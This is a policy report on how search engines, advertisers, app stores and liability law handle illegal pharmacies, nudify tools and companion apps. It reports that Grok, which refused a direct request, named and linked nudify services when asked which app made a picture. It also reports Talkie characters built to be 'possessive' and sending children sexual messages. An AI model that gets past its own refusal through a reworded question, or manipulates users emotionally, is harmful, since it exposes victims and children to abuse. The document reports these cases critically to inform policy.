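In 2012 the researchers collected the stock lists of 265 pharmacies that used the method. Only 60 were among the 9,679 sites that NABP told customers to avoid, so a search engine that removed every pharmacy on NABP's list would have missed 77 per cent of the 265. More than half of the pharmacies fell into eight groups with similar stock. This suggests that they relied on a few suppliers, which may have been a weakness.

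After the ban, illegal pharmacies also got themselves listed on the search engines' shopping pages, according to *Prevalence and Global Health Implications of Social Media in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising*. A decade later they were still easy to find. *COVID-19 Treatments Sold Online Without Prescription Requirements in the United States* classifies 117 sites that turned up on three search engines. Only 10 were legitimate, and 74 were in LegitScript's worst category. *Accessibility of Low-cost Insulin From Illegitimate Internet Pharmacies* identifies 49 online sellers of two common insulins, of which 29 were illegitimate, 7 were legitimate and 13 were unclassified.

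The problem returned with AI-written search answers. *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* reports tests in which 13 per cent of the links in Google's early AI search answers led to illegal or unlicensed pharmacies, as did 19 per cent of those from Microsoft's Bing Chat.

### Licence rules for gambling advertisements

Google took a similar approach in Germany in 2024, when it began accepting gambling advertisements only from operators with a German licence. The rule is easy to apply and stops unlicensed casinos from buying a place above licensed competitors.

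But the casino can still pay other people to promote it in the unpaid results. Australia's regulator has ordered blocks on sites that posed as independent casino reviewers but were paid promoters. No study like the American pharmacy one seems to have measured whether German players moved to licensed sites. The pharmacy figures suggest that casual players would be the most likely to move, while those looking for something licensed sites do not offer would keep searching.

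### How people reach nudify sites

The largest nudify sites hardly use search advertising. ISD estimated that only 1,406 of the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites between December 2025 and February 2026 came through paid search.

| Route to the site | Visits | Share of all visits | Share of visits that were not direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as a typed address or a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52% | |
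| Unpaid search | 40.3 million | 25% | 53% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16% | 34% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 4% | 8% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 3% | 6% |
| Paid search | 1,406 | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |

Closing one route to the sites could immediately remove, at most, the share of visits that arrive by that route. A complete ban on search and display advertising would affect less than 3 per cent of visits. Even if every visitor from social media had clicked on a paid advertisement, the limit for an advertising ban would be 6.3 per cent. Removing the sites from unpaid search results would affect up to a quarter of visits.

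The effect could grow over time, because people who now visit directly must have discovered the site somehow. If they first arrived by the other routes in the proportions shown in the last column, search would be the original source of about 53 per cent of all visits and advertising of about 6 per cent. These figures are generous upper limits on the share of visits a ban could prevent, because they assume that nobody who lost one route would find another, as many of the pharmacies' customers did.

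Search engines could do much more to limit access to nudify tools. When ISD searched for the tools on Google, Bing and Yahoo, all three returned links to them on the first page. Articles recommending particular tools also ranked near the top, including one on a website about crochet. If a search engine removed only the tools' own sites from its results, people could still find them through these articles.

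Promoters of the tools have also revived the pharmacies' methods. Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, found that Google results from August to October 2025 included advertising documents planted on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. A search engine can't remove Harvard from its results, so it has to find and remove each document. Patane also found 54 public chats on an AI platform in which promoters asked for articles that would rank well on Google. More than 80 per cent of the chats linked to a page advertising companion apps or AI pornography services, so the method isn't confined to nudify tools. Promoters who earn commission on each sale have good reason to replace whatever a search engine takes down.

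Chatbots are a newer way to find such tools. Their makers can train them to refuse to name them, but a chatbot that refuses one version of the question may still answer another. ISD asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, and all of them declined, including Grok, which is built into the social network X. But Patane found public exchanges on X in which Grok had named nudify services and linked to them when users asked which app had made a picture.

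### Meta's attempt to keep nudify advertisements out

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, forbids advertisements for nudify tools. In June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind CrushAI, in its home jurisdiction, Hong Kong. According to Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025), the company had kept placing advertisements after Meta repeatedly removed them. The lawsuit aimed to stop CrushAI from advertising on Meta's platforms and did not seek to close the tool.

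Meta announced at the same time that it had built software to recognise advertisements for nudify tools even when they contained no nudity, and to find copies of advertisements it had already removed. It said it had also given other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses of offending apps and sites since March.

The advertisements continued even as Meta announced the lawsuit, when Indicator quickly found 13 live ones for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudify tools. Indicator's later report *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* counted 4,215 advertisements for 15 services since 11 June, of which 163 were still running. Its *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at more than 25,000.

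Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) counted another 11,336 ads from February 2026 onwards. Meta removed 86 per cent of them, but many had already reached users. These totals include only the ads reporters found, so they cannot show whether the problem was getting better or worse.

At least 5,909 of the 11,336 advertisements, or 52 per cent, promoted web domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have caught these by checking new advertisements against those reports, without advanced image recognition. Meta said that criminals were changing their tactics to avoid detection. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project argued that Meta could stop the advertisements before they appeared but would lose revenue by doing so.

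Meta does have some real difficulty blocking these advertisements. CrushAI had used dozens of domains and hundreds of advertiser accounts. Patane describes advertisements that promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos without mentioning undressing, and linked to sites built to show automated checkers a harmless page. An advertising company that checks only the picture and the link can miss what the product does.

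Google's pharmacy rule worked better on paid clicks because a pharmacy had to have a certificate before its advertisement could appear. Paid clicks on the banned sites fell almost to zero within seven months. Meta accepts most advertisers and then looks for the bad ones, so a banned promoter can return under another name. Indicator found that Meta appeared to let advertisers in the European Union give fake or nonsensical names, while the names it displayed in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate. Meta could therefore check identities more strictly than it does in Europe. Stricter checks would make a ban harder to escape, though they would not prove that a product was safe.

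### Why new applications have more to lose

CrushAI depended on Meta far more than the largest nudify sites do. It got about 90 per cent of its traffic from Meta's platforms in early 2025, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*. Facebook and Instagram together supplied only about 855,000 of the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites, or 0.5 per cent. Indicator found that most of the advertisements on Meta were for smaller services, typically with tens of thousands of visits or downloads a month. The popular services relied more on links from pornography sites and seemed to have a steady supply of returning customers.

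An eBay experiment that Chesnes and colleagues describe helps explain the difference. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, people clicked on its unpaid link instead. Advertisements on more general searches had little effect on people who already used eBay but brought in new customers. A business that people already know can do without much of its advertising, but an unknown business has no existing customers to rely on.

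Suppose Mia has 2,000 subscribers, loses a tenth of its subscribers each month, and gains 200 new ones a month, half of them through advertisements. Without advertisements, it would still have about 1,530 subscribers after six months. Now suppose a rival app launches with no subscribers, loses them at the same rate, and could also attract 200 a month, nine in ten of them through advertisements. After six months, the rival would have about 940 subscribers with advertising. Without it, the rival would have about 94, and its makers would probably have given up.

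For nudify tools, this means that an advertising ban may protect the biggest sites from new competitors. The ban still has some value, because an advertisement can give someone who had never looked for such a tool the idea of making a fake nude image of a classmate. It does much less to stop people who already use one.

The same ban could be more useful against a new companion app. In their first month, Mia's makers would lose very little if a bank closed their account, but would lose most of their future customers if they could not advertise. An advertising company could require a suicide protocol and an age check before accepting their first advertisement, when adding both would cost the makers less than failing to find subscribers. The advertising company would first need a way to check that the safeguards worked, and companion apps have no equivalent of a gambling licence.

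## Can app stores keep unsafe AI applications out?

Unlike most advertising companies, Apple and Google examine each new app before customers see it. They can also withdraw an app from every country at once. Yet they approved dozens of apps that could turn a photo of a clothed woman into a nude, and a companion app whose characters allegedly sent children sexual messages. They removed many of these apps after outsiders complained. Some developers responded to complaints by adding safeguards, mostly when the unsafe feature was not their main product.

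### What a store controls

To put Mia on iPhones, her makers open a developer account with Apple and submit the app with a description, screenshots and the answers about its content that determine its age rating. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) also require them to give reviewers a working login and keep their servers running during the review. If the reviewers approve the app, Apple lists it, ranks it in search results and can handle its payments. Apple also sells advertisements in those results. Google does much the same for Android phones, though an outside body sets the age ratings.

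A store can put pressure on a developer by refusing an update or removing the app. Its heaviest penalty is to close the developer's account, because that removes all of the developer's apps from the store.

But Mia's instructions sit on a server that the store does not control. Her makers could delete a safety rule the day after approval without changing the program on the phone, so they would have no update to submit for review.

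Age ratings are also a weak protection, because they rely on what the developer declares and do not check the user's age. In early 2026, one app in Apple's store that could digitally undress a woman in a photograph was rated for ages nine and up.

### Three audits of the stores

That app appears in the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026. The watchdog group searched both stores for apps that could undress people and tested them on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. It found 64 different apps, with 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's and 38 in both. The group used only free features, so it may have missed some apps that require payment before use.

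Both companies' rules already banned such apps, and Google's even covered apps that only claim to undress people as a joke. After the group and the broadcaster CNBC contacted the companies, Apple removed 27 of the apps and Google removed 31, by the group's count. That was a little over half of the listings in each store.

The Tech Transparency Project's next audit, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms. About 40 per cent of the apps it found could undress a woman or put her in very little clothing. Thirty-one of the apps it identified were rated suitable for minors. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. The two audits used different methods, so comparing them does not show whether such apps were becoming more or less common. San Francisco's city attorney was still reporting nudify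 apps to both companies in July.

The April audit also showed that the stores were helping customers find the apps. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for a nudify app. In both stores, autocomplete suggestions led to more such apps. An app store chooses every product in its results and every advertisement beside them, whereas a web search engine has to rank millions of pages it has never approved.

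Both audits began with searches for suspicious words, so they were likely to miss apps with innocent descriptions. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) studied one such group, face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another person's body, usually as a joke. The researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown universities, found 420 apps by searching for "face swap". They excluded 265 that lacked the right feature, were no longer in the store or would not run. They tested whether the other 155 would make a nude image of a chosen person, using four pairs of AI-generated images that covered men and women with light and dark skin.

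| Audit | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January: apps that could undress someone | 47 | 55 |
| Tech Transparency Project, April: such apps among top search results | 18 of 46 (39%) | 20 of 49 (41%) |
| Daffalla and colleagues: face-swap apps that made a nude image in all four tests | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |

Of the 155 face-swap apps, 109 failed every test, 30 refused every time and 16 refused only sometimes. Eight of those 16 failed only on images of people with dark skin, and three only on images of people with light skin. A filter can therefore pass a quick check and still leave some people unprotected. Several apps warned users not to make explicit images and then made them anyway.

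None of the 155 apps' store descriptions mentioned undressing anyone, so a reviewer who only read them would have found nothing wrong. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. About half the apps charged for the feature, typically between five and eight dollars, so access to test all 155 would have cost less than $1,000. Apple and Google could run a similar test before approving any face-swap app. Zeng told Indicator that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

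The difference between the stores is unlikely to be due to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that apps in Google's store did better because Google required apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple had no such specific rule. If they are right, a store's rule can get safeguards into products that few governments could reach. The Android developers were most often based in India and China, and only three of the 70 Android apps came from the United States. The audit does not prove that the rule caused the difference, since different developers may build for each store. Well over half of the apps in Google's store failed despite the rule.

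Some of the apps counted by the Tech Transparency Project stayed in the stores because the companies disagreed with it about what was forbidden, which makes it hard for developers to satisfy both. The watchdog counted apps that put a woman in a bikini, which it considered a breach of Google's ban on apps that "degrade or objectify people". A lawyer for Reface, one of the most popular face-swap apps, replied that Google had investigated the app after the January audit and found that it complied with every policy. The companion app Kindroid refused to make a topless image but supplied one in a bikini, and its maker said the filter was working as designed.

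### Apps that change after approval

Developers can hide what an app does even from a careful reviewer. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. Many of the apps were presented as everyday services, such as language lessons or workout coaching. Under certain conditions, they loaded a web page that turned users' uploaded photographs into explicit images and videos, including scenes of rape. Customers could pay through Apple's and Google's payment services.

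Bouchaud, who examined the apps' code, told WIRED that each newly downloaded app sent information about the user to a server, which determined whether the app showed its harmless version or its explicit one. The network had apparently been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week. At that rate, removing one app or closing one account would barely interrupt the business.

Other kinds of apps use the same trick as nudify tools. *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!, describes apps that turned into gambling sites after passing Apple's review. The news site Context found a simpler version in four apps that looked innocent in Apple's store while their makers openly advertised them on Facebook and Instagram for removing women's clothes.

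Store staff could use those advertisements to catch the apps. WIRED found that the network it investigated also advertised on Meta's platforms, with links to the apps' store pages. If staff rechecked apps after approval, and reached them through the same advertisements as customers did, they would have a better chance of seeing the explicit version. They would also need to trace the rest of each network through its shared servers, as ISD did with nudify sites.

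### Apple's new rules

Apple revised its App Store rules on 16 October 2026. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rule 1.2 now names intimate images made without a person's consent and covers AI apps that create content. Apple says developers must actively prevent and remove such images, including those made with AI. A new rule, 2.5.19, forbids apps from presenting one purpose to reviewers and revealing another after approval. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that developers who break this rule can lose their accounts as well as the app.

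Apple says it had long banned both nudify apps and hidden features, so the revision mainly gives developers a clearer warning and penalty. Tsai, a software developer who writes about Apple, argues that reviewers cannot prevent this kind of deception, only punish it afterwards. The WIRED findings support his argument, although Apple could remove deceptive apps sooner by checking more often after approval.

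The rules would do less to make a companion app safe. Rule 1.2 requires a filter against objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Mia's makers could provide all four and still have no plan for a user who mentions suicide.

Apple has a procedure that would suit such a plan. According to guideline wording reported in MacRumors's *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), it can remove an app until the developer demonstrates improvements. Developers can lose their accounts immediately for repeated or especially serious breaches. The chance to return, which banks seldom offer merchants they drop, gives Mia's makers a reason to fix the app, provided that Apple tells them what is wrong.

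### Developers who say they lost their accounts unfairly

Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review team, argues that Apple often fails to do that. He wrote many of the rules and says he kept them vague on purpose, so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers could not exploit the wording. He thinks this works only if the reviewer tells the developer what was wrong.

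Shoemaker describes the developer of an AI photo app whose account Apple closed under a rule against manipulative or misleading conduct. He says Apple's letter did not identify the app, version or date, include a screenshot, or explain which kind of misconduct Apple meant. When he ran Apple's app review team, a separate fraud department closed accounts under this rule for offences such as payment fraud and fake reviews. Since about mid-2026, he says, reviewers have been closing accounts themselves with no apparent oversight. A reviewer frustrated by a developer's repeated resubmissions may now also decide whether that developer is dishonest.

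His evidence comes from individual cases, and nobody outside Apple seems to know how many honest developers have lost accounts. Rechsteiner reports that Apple says it closed more than 193,000 accounts for fraud and abuse in the previous year, but the total does not show how many closures were mistakes.

Even a few mistaken account closures could discourage developers from adding safeguards. A developer who discovers that an app can make nude images has to change it and submit it for review again. If another submission might lead the store to remove all of the developer's apps, keeping quiet about the flaw may seem safer. A network that publishes dozens of disguised apps a week has much less to lose from a closure, whether or not it is justified.

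### The removal of Talkie

In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a companion app much like Mia but far larger. Its users often role-play romances with its characters. About 11 million people used its app and website in October, according to an estimate in *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). MiniMax, a Shanghai-based AI company listed in Hong Kong, owns Talkie and sells it through a subsidiary in Singapore. Talkie is an offshore companion app but not a thin wrapper, because MiniMax builds its own models, so no outside model supplier could cut it off.

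The removal followed an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom. Parents in Australia and the United States told the reporters that Talkie's characters had sent their children sexual and verbally abusive messages, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). A survey by Australia's online safety regulator found that about 50,000 Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used the app. Both stores rated it 18+, but users only had to state their age. Google's store had rated it suitable for 13-year-olds as recently as April.

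Company documents suggested that MiniMax had designed Talkie to be hard to stop using. One stated aim was to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users (Faisal, 2026, *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*). Managers told engineers to give chatbots lower scores in testing if they could not keep a conversation going. In published code, MiniMax instructed characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". Users of Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, averaged more than 70 minutes a day on the apps.

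The reporters also questioned what happened to the conversations. Talkie told users their chats were private, but two patents held by MiniMax subsidiaries describe ways to train AI models on such conversations. MiniMax did not answer the ABC's questions.

Apple removed Talkie worldwide after the reporters asked it for comment. Tracking by CompanionHunt, cited by Faisal, shows that the app disappeared on 17 and 18 November from all 51 national stores that offered it. Some news reports date the removal a week later, which is probably when it became public. The app remained available on its own website and on Google's store, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. Copies already on iPhones kept working, so a child already using Talkie could continue.

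Apple removed Talkie for sexual content, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026). That reason leaves out much of what the investigation found. MiniMax could presumably make the characters less sexual and return with them still possessive and designed to hold a child's attention for over an hour a day.

Apple had also removed Talkie in 2024, for objectionable material created by users, and MiniMax released a new version in 2025. The first removal evidently did not give children lasting protection. It may have prompted some safeguards, since Talkie refused to undress a woman in a photograph when the Tech Transparency Project tested it in April 2026. But a filter on photographs would not stop the app's characters from sending the kind of messages that upset parents. By early December there was no public sign that MiniMax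 had changed the app since the second removal.

Faisal says other companion and character-chat apps have left Apple's store since mid-October. Indicator had earlier reported almost 500 companion apps in the stores. One of the researchers who studied them said their makers seemed to rely mainly on complaints from people whose likenesses had been used, instead of preventing the misuse. Apple similarly depended on outsiders with Talkie, which it had approved in 2025 and removed only after journalists called.

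### Whether the threat of removal makes apps safer

The clearest improvements came from developers whose apps had a purpose other than making nude images. In January the Tech Transparency Project told a Polish company that its dress-up app could make such images. A representative replied that the company had released an update that day with stronger checks on the photographs users uploaded and the images the app produced, but that the iPhone version would take longer. Another developer said it had removed or restricted its lingerie and bikini templates.

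Those are the developers' own claims, but the group did retest two other apps in April. DreamFace and RemakeFace had both produced nudity in January and no longer did, although both would still show a woman in a bikini. Apple had removed DreamFace after the first audit but Google had kept it, according to Android Authority. Its developer therefore had reason to change the app, both to return to Apple's store and to stay in Google's. The developers did not explain the changes, and bad publicity may have influenced them as much as the stores did.

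A developer in Tokyo sold a wrapper, a chat and photo app that passed users' pictures to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the April audit, the app produced a partly nude image, while Grok's own app refused to undress anyone. The developer said he had not known the model could produce such material and had since tightened the moderation settings. He also renamed the app, which had been advertised as uncensored, and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+. Nobody seems to have published a retest, but if his account is accurate, a small developer changed a safeguard within days because somebody pointed out the problem.

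Grok itself is a less certain example. AppleInsider reported that Apple threatened to remove it from the store in 2026 after people used it to undress women and children in photographs. By the April audit, Grok was refusing such requests. Apple's threat may have helped, but xAI had other reasons to act. Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general had all opened investigations in January, and three American senators had called for the stores to remove Grok.

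The network that WIRED investigated is not known to have made any such improvement. Its customers came for the explicit images, and the language lessons existed only to satisfy reviewers. Many other developers in the audits did not reply to the researchers, and emails to two of them bounced.

A store could require companion apps to have a suicide-prevention protocol and reinstate a removed app once it added one. Checking that the protocol worked would take much more testing than checking whether an app will make a nude image.

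### What the web leaves open

Apple directs developers whose products do not suit its store to the open internet, where they need no reviewer's approval or age rating. Parents can set a child's phone to block apps rated 18+, but they have to restrict web browsing separately to block the equivalent website.

Phone owners can sometimes install apps from outside the official app stores. Android allows this widely, and Apple allows other app stores in some places, including the European Union. Apple's October changes stop apps that enable human trafficking or child exploitation from being distributed this way, but Apple announced no similar block on nudify apps.

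A developer that leaves the store still loses customers, and Mia's makers might accept a few safety rules to keep them. The busiest nudify sites would lose less by being kept out, because they already have large audiences on the web.

A safeguard added to satisfy a store could protect web users too, because the app and the website often send messages to the same server. But a developer can easily give each version its own rules. In the January audit, one video app's iPhone version blocked a request to undress a woman, but its Android version carried it out. Mia's makers could likewise keep a version with strict safeguards in Apple's store and one with weaker safeguards on their website, unless Apple required adequate safeguards on both as a condition of staying in the store.

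## Does legal liability make intermediaries act?

Apple and Google removed many nudify apps only after a watchdog, a reporter or a city official had found them. A legislature can push such companies to search for these apps themselves by making them financially liable when they don't. American prosecutors tried to hold companies that served illegal pharmacies liable, and the results ranged from a $500 million forfeiture to a collapsed trial. California has since passed a law that avoids the main weakness in those cases, but it covers only fake pornography, and an older federal law may limit it further.

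### Why a third party might have to pay

The law usually punishes whoever did wrong. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when it should also punish somebody who did not commit the wrong or gain most from it, but could have prevented it. Kraakman called such a third party a gatekeeper because it can stop the wrong by withholding its help. For example, an accountant can stop a client's fraud by refusing to approve false accounts.

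The economic case for liability depends on who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a nudify site does $100,000 of harm a year. Its hosting company could close the account for perhaps $200 of staff time, while a prosecutor might spend more than $100,000 tracing the owner through three countries. The host has little reason to act, because it collects the site's fees and bears none of the harm. If a court can make the host pay for some of that harm, closing the account becomes cheaper for the host than keeping it open.

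Kraakman thought this kind of liability was justified only under four conditions. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter serious misconduct, and the gatekeeper must lack a good enough reason of its own to prevent it. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.

Offshore sellers meet the first condition. Tim Mackey and Camille Guerra found more than 100 American court cases about online pharmacies and concluded that existing law did not effectively deter the trade, according to CaseyGerry, Guerra's law firm. The conditions about detecting and stopping misconduct are harder to meet, because a host cannot easily tell how Mia responds to a suicidal user, and a nudify site can change hosts within a day.

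When checking customers is expensive, a gatekeeper may drop harmless ones as well. Suppose a host charges each of 100 companion apps $240 a year and expects one of them to cost it a $25,000 penalty, but cannot tell which. It would earn $24,000 from the apps and lose $25,000, so it saves $1,000 by dropping all 100. The 99 harmless apps lose their server, and the host has no reason to consider the loss to their users.

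Regulators can instead order a company to inspect the businesses it deals with and punish those that break the rules. This saves the regulator staff and money. But *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article about companies in this position, warns that a badly designed duty gives them unaccountable power. The game makers faced this problem when they could not find out whether Mastercard or a payment processor had banned their work.

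A legislature can reduce over-blocking by making an intermediary liable only for wrongdoers it knew about. Prosecutors then have to prove what the company knew, which was difficult in one of the three big pharmacy cases.

### What Google, UPS and FedEx knew

Google knew as early as 2003 that it was generally illegal for Canadian pharmacies to ship prescription drugs to Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. It blocked advertisements from pharmacies in other foreign countries but kept accepting them from Canadian ones. It also knew many of these pharmacies sold drugs after an online consultation instead of a valid prescription. Its staff helped some of them improve their advertisements and websites until 2009.

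The investigation began with a fraud suspect who had fled to Mexico and advertised illegal drugs through Google from there. After his arrest, he told investigators how he had used the advertising system, and they set up undercover websites to advertise through it. After Google learned of the investigation in 2009, it began requiring the pharmacy certificates that nearly ended paid clicks on banned sites, and hired an outside company to catch advertisers that got past its checks.

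In 2011 Google admitted that it had improperly helped Canadian pharmacies that advertised with it, and forfeited $500 million. That sum included both Google's revenue from the advertisements and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers, so Google gave up more than it had earned.

Some UPS employees knew between 2003 and 2010 that internet pharmacies were using the company to ship drugs without valid prescriptions, but UPS set up no procedure for closing their accounts. In March 2013 it agreed to forfeit $40 million that these pharmacies had paid it and to adopt a compliance programme to keep them out, according to the DEA's *UPS Agrees To Forfeit $40 Million In Payments From Illicit Online Pharmacies* (2013). In return, prosecutors agreed not to charge it.

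A delivery company that forfeits all the revenue from a customer loses much more than its profit on that customer, because most of the revenue goes on vehicles, fuel and wages. If the company keeps 10 cents of each dollar as profit, forfeiting one dollar cancels the profit on ten dollars of revenue. An app store spends much less to earn its commission on one more sale, so a penalty that took only the commission would deter it less.

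FedEx fought its case, in which prosecutors accused it of conspiring with two online pharmacies over ten years, according to Courthouse News' *FedEx Ducks Illicit Drug-Shipment Case*. The Christian Science Monitor's *UPS to pay $40 million for illegal drug deliveries* reported that FedEx had said in 2013 it could immediately stop shipping for suspect pharmacies if investigators gave it a list, but they had declined to. American banks had asked for a list of illegal gambling sites for much the same reason, and regulators had also refused.

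Before the trial, prosecutors signed an agreement to gain more time to file charges, but it named the wrong FedEx company. Because of this mistake, Judge Charles Breyer threw out many of the charges in March 2016. The law firm DLA Piper (2016) quotes his remark that prosecutors could have checked FedEx's structure on public websites.

To prove the remaining charges, prosecutors had to show that FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended them to be distributed illegally. Before the trial, Breyer doubted that they could, according to AJOT's *FedEx Beats U.S. Case Over Illegal Online Drug Shipments*. The Spokesman-Review reported that he asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who, according to FedEx, had talked to the company regularly but never told it to stop serving any pharmacy. Prosecutors dropped the case on the day the agents were due to testify. Breyer called FedEx "factually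 innocent" and said that it had repeatedly asked the agency for the name of a customer it should cut off, according to WNYC's *Justice Department Drops Charge That FedEx Shipped For Illegal Pharmacies*.

The evidence against Google was much stronger than the evidence against FedEx. Google's staff had worked on the advertisements, and its ban on pharmacies from other countries showed that it could identify advertisers to refuse. The contrast between UPS and FedEx is harder to explain by what each company knew, because UPS settled before any court tested the evidence against it. FedEx (2016) said after its victory that many companies would not have had the courage or resources to defend themselves. FedEx was not a neutral source, but the threat of prosecution did change UPS's behaviour without a trial.

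These cases suggest that liability works best when an enforcer can show that a company knew about a particular seller. Investigators can establish this by giving the company the seller's name and keeping a record of the notice. Giving notice costs much less than a ten-year conspiracy case, and it gives an honest company the information it needs to act.

### The American shield for online platforms

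Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects an online service from lawsuits that would treat it as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can generally sue the user but not the website. The protection does not cover federal crimes, so it did not prevent the pharmacy prosecutions.

Congress passed Section 230 because early court decisions had left websites to choose between trying to remove every unlawful post, removing none, and not accepting posts at all. EPIC, an American privacy group, calls this the "moderator's dilemma" on its case page *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation*. It is a form of the over-blocking problem, since a company that may have to pay for any post has good reason to delete too many.

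Courts have often applied the same protection to app stores. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its store as safe while it carried many "pig butchering" apps, which scammers use to steal from people through fake cryptocurrency investments. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

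### Whether taking payment is publishing

Another group of plaintiffs has spent six years trying to get around the liability shield. They lost money on "social casino" apps, which sell virtual chips for games such as slot machines but do not let players cash out their winnings. They say the apps break state gambling laws, and they sued Apple, Google and Meta, which distributed the apps, processed chip payments and kept commissions of up to 30 per cent.

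In 2022 Judge Edward Davila divided the gamblers' complaint into three theories. According to Meta's appeal brief (2026), he ruled that Section 230 protected the platforms for hosting and promoting the games, but not for handling the purchases. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Punts On Online Gamblers' Suits Against Tech Platforms* reports that he wrote that the payment claims rested on the platforms' "own bad acts". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, dismissed the platforms' appeal without deciding who was right, because it found a fault in the order allowing the appeal.

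The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint around the payments, and in 2025 Davila refused to dismiss any of it. Tech Digest reported that he again let the companies appeal immediately. Both sides filed their main arguments between April and July 2026, and by early December there was no sign of a decision.

Apple (2026) argues in its brief that a duty not to process these payments amounts to a duty not to distribute particular content for money, and that Section 230 contains no exception for payments. Google (2026) adds that it offers the same payment service to every app. An app store could also argue that taking payment does not stop it from being a publisher, just as a newspaper remains one when it charges readers. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, describes helping creators get paid as part of publishing their work.

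The *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports the plaintiffs. EPIC argues that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it would impose a duty to monitor and remove other people's content, and that duty comes from the company's role as a publisher. EPIC says a company that sells gambling chips should have to obey gambling law like any other seller.

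The strength of EPIC's argument depends on what a store would have to do to comply. Apple could leave a casino game in its store and switch off the sale of chips. But Apple would first have to examine what games do to decide which payments to refuse, and that looks more like monitoring content. There is less need for this if someone else has already identified the illegal app.

Even if the plaintiffs won completely, a duty based on payments would not cover AI apps that give their images away. The Tech Transparency Project used only free features to find its nudify apps. However, a store that had to stop an app's payments would probably remove the whole app, because it earns little from an app that sells nothing.

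Another recent ruling has made Section 230 less valuable to companies, whatever the court decides about payments. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge refuses to apply the shield (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The casino companies needed Davila's permission to appeal early. Others may have to pay for years of litigation before they find out whether Section 230 protected them. Cope, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this burdens small services as well as large ones. Small services are also the most likely to drop a customer at the first complaint.

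### California's thirty-day rule

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, was already suing the owners of nudify sites when he sponsored a state bill to cover their suppliers. He told legislators that the law then in force did not apply to companies that helped the sites operate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The governor signed the bill in October 2025.

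Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the creation and sharing of a non-consensual sexual deepfake can be liable for it. A supplier's knowledge would usually be hard to prove, so the law lets a victim or a public prosecutor send the supplier evidence that it is helping to keep a "deepfake pornography service" running. If the supplier does not take all necessary steps within 30 days to stop helping, the court presumes that it broke the law.

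The notice tells the supplier which customer to drop, which solves the problem that made the FedEx case fail. A teenager whose classmate used a nudify site on her could send a notice herself, naming the site, describing the supplier's service and giving her contact details. A victim who sues successfully can recover up to $50,000 without proving financial loss, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice.

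The rule could be powerful against companies that provide services to nudify websites. ISD found no sign that Cloudflare knew it was serving 104 of them, but a prosecutor could inform it by email. However, the law exempts anything that Section 230 protects, and a hosting company can argue that Section 230 was written to protect hosting. The law also says internet providers are not liable for merely carrying traffic. A payment company would have a weaker case for protection if the Ninth Circuit sides with the casino plaintiffs.

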